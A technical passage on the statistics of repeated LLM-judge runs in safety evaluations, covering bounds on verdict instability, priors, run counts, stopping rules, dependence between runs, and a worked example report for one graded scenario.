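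Libert and colleagues, by contrast, don't penalise a model for declining to act in a hard case, as long as it declines consistently. They count a near-even split as a failure because it means treating identical cases in opposite ways. Someone whose account is blocked on one run but would have been left alone on the next has a fair complaint, even if reasonable people could disagree about the case.

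A label for unclear cases might satisfy both views, since a judge could then return "unclear" every time instead of alternating between two confident verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for open-ended advice instead of a verdict, the models avoided blaming or clearing anyone in 21.0% of replies, compared with 2.0% or less in two formats that asked for a label. The 21.0% is probably too high, because the LLM that sorted the replies recorded "no verdict" at least twice as often as human readers did. Those two formats already offered a label for missing information, but the models hardly used it, so a judge given an "unclear" label may not use it either.

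Human labels could help to separate ambiguity from noise. If several people independently grade the stable and unstable scenarios and disagree mainly on the unstable ones, the judge's variation probably reflects something in the text. If they agree on the unstable ones, the problem is more likely to lie in the judge or its instructions.

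## How many runs are enough, and what should be reported?

Three matching verdicts are weak evidence of stability. If a judge chooses between two verdicts and gives one of them 80% of the time, three runs will all match 52% of the time ($0.8^3 + 0.2^3$).

Matching runs do limit how unstable the judge could be. If each run has a chance $q$ of giving some other verdict, $n$ runs all match with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

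$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Matching runs | Upper bound on the chance of a different verdict |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Above about 20 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$. Zhu and Zhang (2026) use the same formula in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They simulated a test 500 times and it never passed, so they put its chance of passing below 0.6%.

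Strictly, the bound holds only for a verdict named before the runs. If the evaluator takes the verdict from the runs, the bound can fail more often when there are only three. For example, a judge that is equally likely to pick any of three verdicts is unanimous over three runs 11% of the time, yet its true chance of giving a different verdict is 67%, just above the bound. By ten runs, this makes no practical difference.

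*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) has the same problem with rare errors. It notes that some models fail so rarely on some questions that the failure rate may be above zero but undetectable within the budget, and it leaves those cases out of its results. An evaluator of verdicts could instead report the upper bound.

A bootstrap interval would hide this uncertainty, because its width is zero when all runs agree. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety scores of ordinary models with those of copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, using ten runs of each. In five of the twelve comparisons, every ordinary run outscored every altered one. The published 95% interval for the chance of this happening is 1.000 to 1.000, even though ten runs of each can't establish that the scores never overlap.

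### What a prior adds

The imaginary runs that gave a Bayesian estimate of entropy work here too. With $a$ of them for each of the $K$ verdicts (a *Dirichlet prior*), the estimated chance that the next run differs after $n$ matching runs is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,a}{n + Ka}$$

On the five-grade scale, the choice of $a$ again makes a large difference.

| Matching runs | $a = 1$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
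| 3 | 50% | 36% | 11% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 16% | 4% |
| 59 | 6% | 3% | 0.7% |

With three runs, estimates from identical data range from 11% to 50%. Ten runs narrow this range in percentage points, but the highest estimate is still seven times the lowest.

The estimate also depends on the number of permitted verdicts. Zhu and Zhang originally planned to use $a = 0.5$ with two labels, which would give a 12.5% chance of a different verdict on the next run after three matching runs. With five grades, the same weight gives 36%, because each of the four unused grades gets half an imaginary run.

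The other scenarios in the test set are a better source for the prior. Suppose 10% of scenarios split 60/40 and the rest never change. Three matching runs then leave a 3% chance that a scenario is one of the unstable ones. If half of the scenarios split 60/40 instead, the chance is 22%. Such a prior only works if the scenario resembles the others. Larsen found instability in most requests for copyrighted text and hardly any in requests about self-harm, so a prior based on all the requests would suit neither group.

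### One scenario or an average over many

The number of runs needed for a single scenario depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. For a 95% chance of seeing a verdict at least once, the evaluator needs 14 runs if the judge returns it 20% of the time, 29 runs if it's 10% of the time, and 59 runs if it's 5%. Estimating a probability near 0.6 to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 runs. Few evaluators can run every scenario that many times.

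An average over many scenarios needs far fewer runs on each. For a random sample of $N$ scenarios, the squared standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_n^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the true values between scenarios and $\sigma_n^2$ is the average variance of one scenario's estimate from $n$ runs. Extra runs reduce only $\sigma_n^2$, while extra scenarios reduce the whole expression.

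Suppose verdicts split 60/40 across runs on 20% of scenarios and never change on the rest, and the evaluator can collect about 500 judgments. The true mean pairwise disagreement is then 9.6%.

| Scenarios | Runs each | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 167 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 20 | 3.9 |

With 500 judgments, running 100 scenarios 5 times each gives an average almost twice as precise as running 25 scenarios 20 times each. Matching that precision with 20 runs per scenario would take about 87 scenarios, or 1,740 judgments. However, 20 runs give much more information about each scenario. If a judge splits 90/10 on a scenario, all the verdicts will match 59% of the time with 5 runs but only 12% with 20.

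Using only a few runs per scenario is safe only if the statistic is unbiased, as pairwise disagreement and the corrected ordinal spread are. In this example the true mean modal share is 0.92, but the average estimate from five runs per scenario is 0.94, and it would be the same with 10,000 scenarios.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to other scenarios. If the 25 scenarios are the only ones that matter, differences between them add no sampling error, and only extra runs can make the average more precise. Writing a good new scenario may also take more work than rerunning an old one.

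Some evidence suggests that benchmark rankings also gain more from extra scenarios than from repeated runs. Ayyagari counted how many of the nine pairs of adjacent models on a ten-model leaderboard were too close to separate. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, resampling only the prompts left six pairs unresolved, and adding the judge's variation did not change that number. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding the judge's variation left one more pair unresolved in one combination and made no difference in the other six.

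A small pilot can show when more repetition stops helping. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running a model ten times on 100 random test items, then choosing enough repeats that the average variance within an item, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variance between items' means. This rule suits an average score, but meeting it does not make any single item's result reliable.

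Ayyagari proposes at least five re-runs per judge. That is reasonable for an average over his 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard, but five matching verdicts on one comparison are still consistent with a 45% chance that another run would give a different verdict.

### Letting the results decide when to stop

Some evaluators let the data set the number of runs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to testing LLM-based software tools, recommends continuing until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) does it in two stages. It takes the standard deviation $s$ from a pilot, which was 64 runs in its own examples, and calculates how many runs will achieve a chosen margin of error $\epsilon$. For a 95% interval, the usual formula is

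$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

This kind of rule fails when the runs are unanimous. Their standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero additional runs, even though this is when the evaluator knows least.

Stopping early can also bias a statistic that would otherwise be correct on average. Suppose an evaluator runs each scenario three times, stops if all three verdicts match, and otherwise continues to ten runs. For the 60/40 judge, pairwise disagreement averages 0.36 instead of 0.48, because 28% of scenarios end early with a score of 0. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the average from the first three runs on every scenario and using the extra runs only to examine the scenarios that split.

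Other recommendations come from looking for the point where more runs add little. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) settled on 50 runs after scoring one image 5,000 times and drawing subsets of increasing size. The spread of the subset averages shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as theory predicts for any judge with independent runs. Four times as many runs therefore always halve the error, so there is no natural stopping point. Whether 50 is enough depends on the precision the evaluator needs, and an image with more variable scores would need more runs for the same precision.

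### SimpleAudit's ten reruns

SimpleAudit, an open-source tool built by Gautam and colleagues, uses ten runs by default. In each run, an auditor LLM questions the model under test over several turns, and a judge grades the conversation on five severity levels, from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, which is the reverse of the scale used for scenarios A, B and C. The tool converts the grades to a score from 0 to 100. Because every run produces a new conversation, the variation comes from the tested model and the auditor as well as the judge.

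Gautam and colleagues tested whether ten runs were enough, using eight Norwegian scenarios. They took the ten runs on each scenario, drew 1,000 random subsets of each size from one to nine, and compared each subset's average with the average of all ten. For the ordinary models, the mean gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. For the altered models, it was below 2 points with three or more runs. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs bring the score within about one point.

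The curve can't support that conclusion, because it has the same overlap as Larsen's comparison with the 20-run majority. If the ten-run average is $\bar x$ and a subset leaves out only the run $x_i$, then

$$\frac{10\bar x - x_i}{9} - \bar x = \frac{\bar x - x_i}{9}$$

The gap with nine runs is therefore exactly one-ninth of the gap with one run, whatever the data. Dividing 8.3 by 9 gives 0.92, which matches the published 0.9. The final point on the curve adds no information to the first, and even an extremely erratic judge would show the same ninefold fall.

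If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the squared gap between a $k$-run average and the average of the ten runs it was drawn from is, on average, $\sigma^2(1/k - 1/10)$. The squared gap between the $k$-run average and the true long-run average is, on average, $\sigma^2/k$. If we start from the published 8.3 points and assume that the gaps shrink in the same way as the standard deviation, the two gaps differ roughly as follows.

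| Runs | Gap from the same ten runs (points) | Gap from the long-run average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.8 |

Ten runs may still be enough for the comparisons SimpleAudit is meant for. The paper's appendix gives these gaps for individual scenarios, and averaging over eight scenarios with independent errors would cut a 2.8-point gap to about 1 point. In a separate test on 36 scenarios, the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of a Norwegian model, Borealis, had standard deviations between runs of 4.4 and 5.0 points. The difference between their ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the 1.4-point gap between the two sizes could be noise. Borealis's 6-point lead over Google's Gemma 3 at the larger size probably isn't noise, if Gemma's scores vary by a similar amount.

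The same overlap affects *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which draws subsets of one to nine from ten runs to decide how often to ask AI search engines about a brand. The overlap hardly matters in the lecture-board experiment, where a subset of 50 is 1% of the 5,000 runs. With ten runs, a fairer check is to compare the average of five runs with the average of the other five, since the two halves share no runs. The squared difference between them then averages $2\sigma^2/5$, twice the expected squared error of a five-run average.

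### Runs that are not independent

Caching is the simplest way for runs to lose their independence. Suppose an evaluator sends ten requests to the 60/40 judge, but five of the replies are stored copies of the first. Fifteen of the 45 pairs must agree, so the expected pairwise disagreement falls from 0.48 to 0.32. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless unique string to each request so that the service can't reuse a reply. This makes the input differ between runs, so it's worth checking on a few scenarios that the string doesn't affect the verdict.

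Runs made close together may also share conditions on the server. Zhu and Zhang tested this with 100 fixed requests, each asking a model at temperature zero to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. They sent the whole set five times a day for two days. Two sets from the same day gave exactly the same ranking on a median of 80.5% of requests, and two sets from different days on 80.0%. Waiting a day made almost no difference. (An exact match on ten places is a strict test. The top-ranked solution was the same about 95% of the time.)

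A repeat over five more days gave nearly the same result, 81.5% and 81.0%. But agreement within a day varied from day to day, between 78.0% and 82.5%, and nothing Zhu and Zhang recorded in advance identified the least stable day.

Server load had a larger effect in a test on self-hosted hardware, with software designed to give the same result at any batch size. Two passes gave different rankings on 1.28% of requests when the server was otherwise idle, and on 10.75% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Ten runs in a quiet hour could therefore make a judge look much steadier than it would be at a busy time. The test covered one model and one software setup, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

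It seems sensible to spread the runs over several days and times of day, and to record when each took place. The evaluator can then compare disagreement within a session with disagreement between sessions. If disagreement is clearly higher between sessions, the verdict distribution has probably shifted, and more runs within one session won't reveal the full variation.

The interval should reflect the same grouping. Ten sets of requests make 45 comparisons, but each set appears in nine of them, so the comparisons aren't independent. Zhu and Zhang therefore resampled whole sets, which gave an interval of 77% to 83% for same-day agreement. For an average over scenarios, the evaluator should resample whole scenarios, since runs on one scenario resemble each other. If all the scenarios were run in a few sessions, the evaluator should resample whole sessions too.

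Resampling raters can make confidence intervals for ordinal spread unreliable. Simulations in *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* used seven raters and 50 items to estimate an average ordinal spread. Intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value 99.4% of the time. Intervals from one bootstrap method were meant to contain it 95% of the time, but did so only 26.2% of the time when both raters and items were resampled. Drawing the same rater twice creates pairs of identical ratings, which lowers the spread in the resamples. The exact percentages depend on the simulated population, in which all the items had the same distribution of ratings.

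### A report for scenario B

Any report should include failed runs, because they may not be random. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict, mostly because the judge exceeded the length limit. Requiring a fixed reply format almost eliminated these failures. A DeepSeek model gave the same malformed reply to one of Zhu and Zhang's requests all ten times. Dropping such replies would remove that request from the results without any sign that it was unusual.

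A service may also use different settings from the ones an evaluator requests. Zhu and Zhang found four cases where a service handled a parameter differently from its documentation, including one that exceeded a limit on reply length 39-fold. Their 24-item checklist includes both the model name requested and the one returned in each reply. Gautam and colleagues would also have evaluators state which claims a result does not support, such as general safety or legal compliance.

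Here is a report for scenario B, with invented settings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | One stored transcript with grading instructions, identical in every run |
| What varied | The judge's reply only |
| Judge | "ExampleJudge 2", same version name in all ten replies |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, explanation before verdict, no memory, caching off |
| Timing | Two runs a day, 7–11 September 2026 |
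| Runs | 10 planned, 10 sent, 0 failed, 0 retried ($n = 10$) |
| Scale | 0 (no harm) to 4 (critical), $K = 5$ |
| Counts, 0 to 4 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 4 |

| Statistic | Observed | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.60 ("no harm") | No general correction | 0.50–0.83 |
| Normalised entropy (divisor $\ln 5$) | 0.418 | 0.449 (Miller–Madow) | 0.28–0.43 |
| Ordinal spread | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.56–1.00 |
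| Pairwise disagreement | 0.533 | Already unbiased | 0.28–0.50 |
| Share graded 3 or above | 0.40 | Already unbiased | 0.17–0.69 |

All five intervals come from the Wilson interval for the probability of "no harm", which runs from 0.31 to 0.83. If the judge uses only the two grades that appeared, this probability determines every statistic in the table, so each interval covers the values the statistic takes over that range. The modal share can't go below 0.5 because one of the two grades always has a probability of at least 0.5.

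The report needs to state the assumption of two grades, since ten runs can't rule out a third grade with a probability as high as 26%. The corrected entropy, corrected spread and pairwise disagreement all lie above their intervals because these estimates can be too high for a single scenario.

The last row matters most for a company that sends transcripts graded 3 or above to a human reviewer. The chance of a review could be from 17% to 69%. Forty more runs with the same proportions of grades would narrow this to between 28% and 54%, which still wouldn't show whether the judge is more likely to return "no harm" or "critical".
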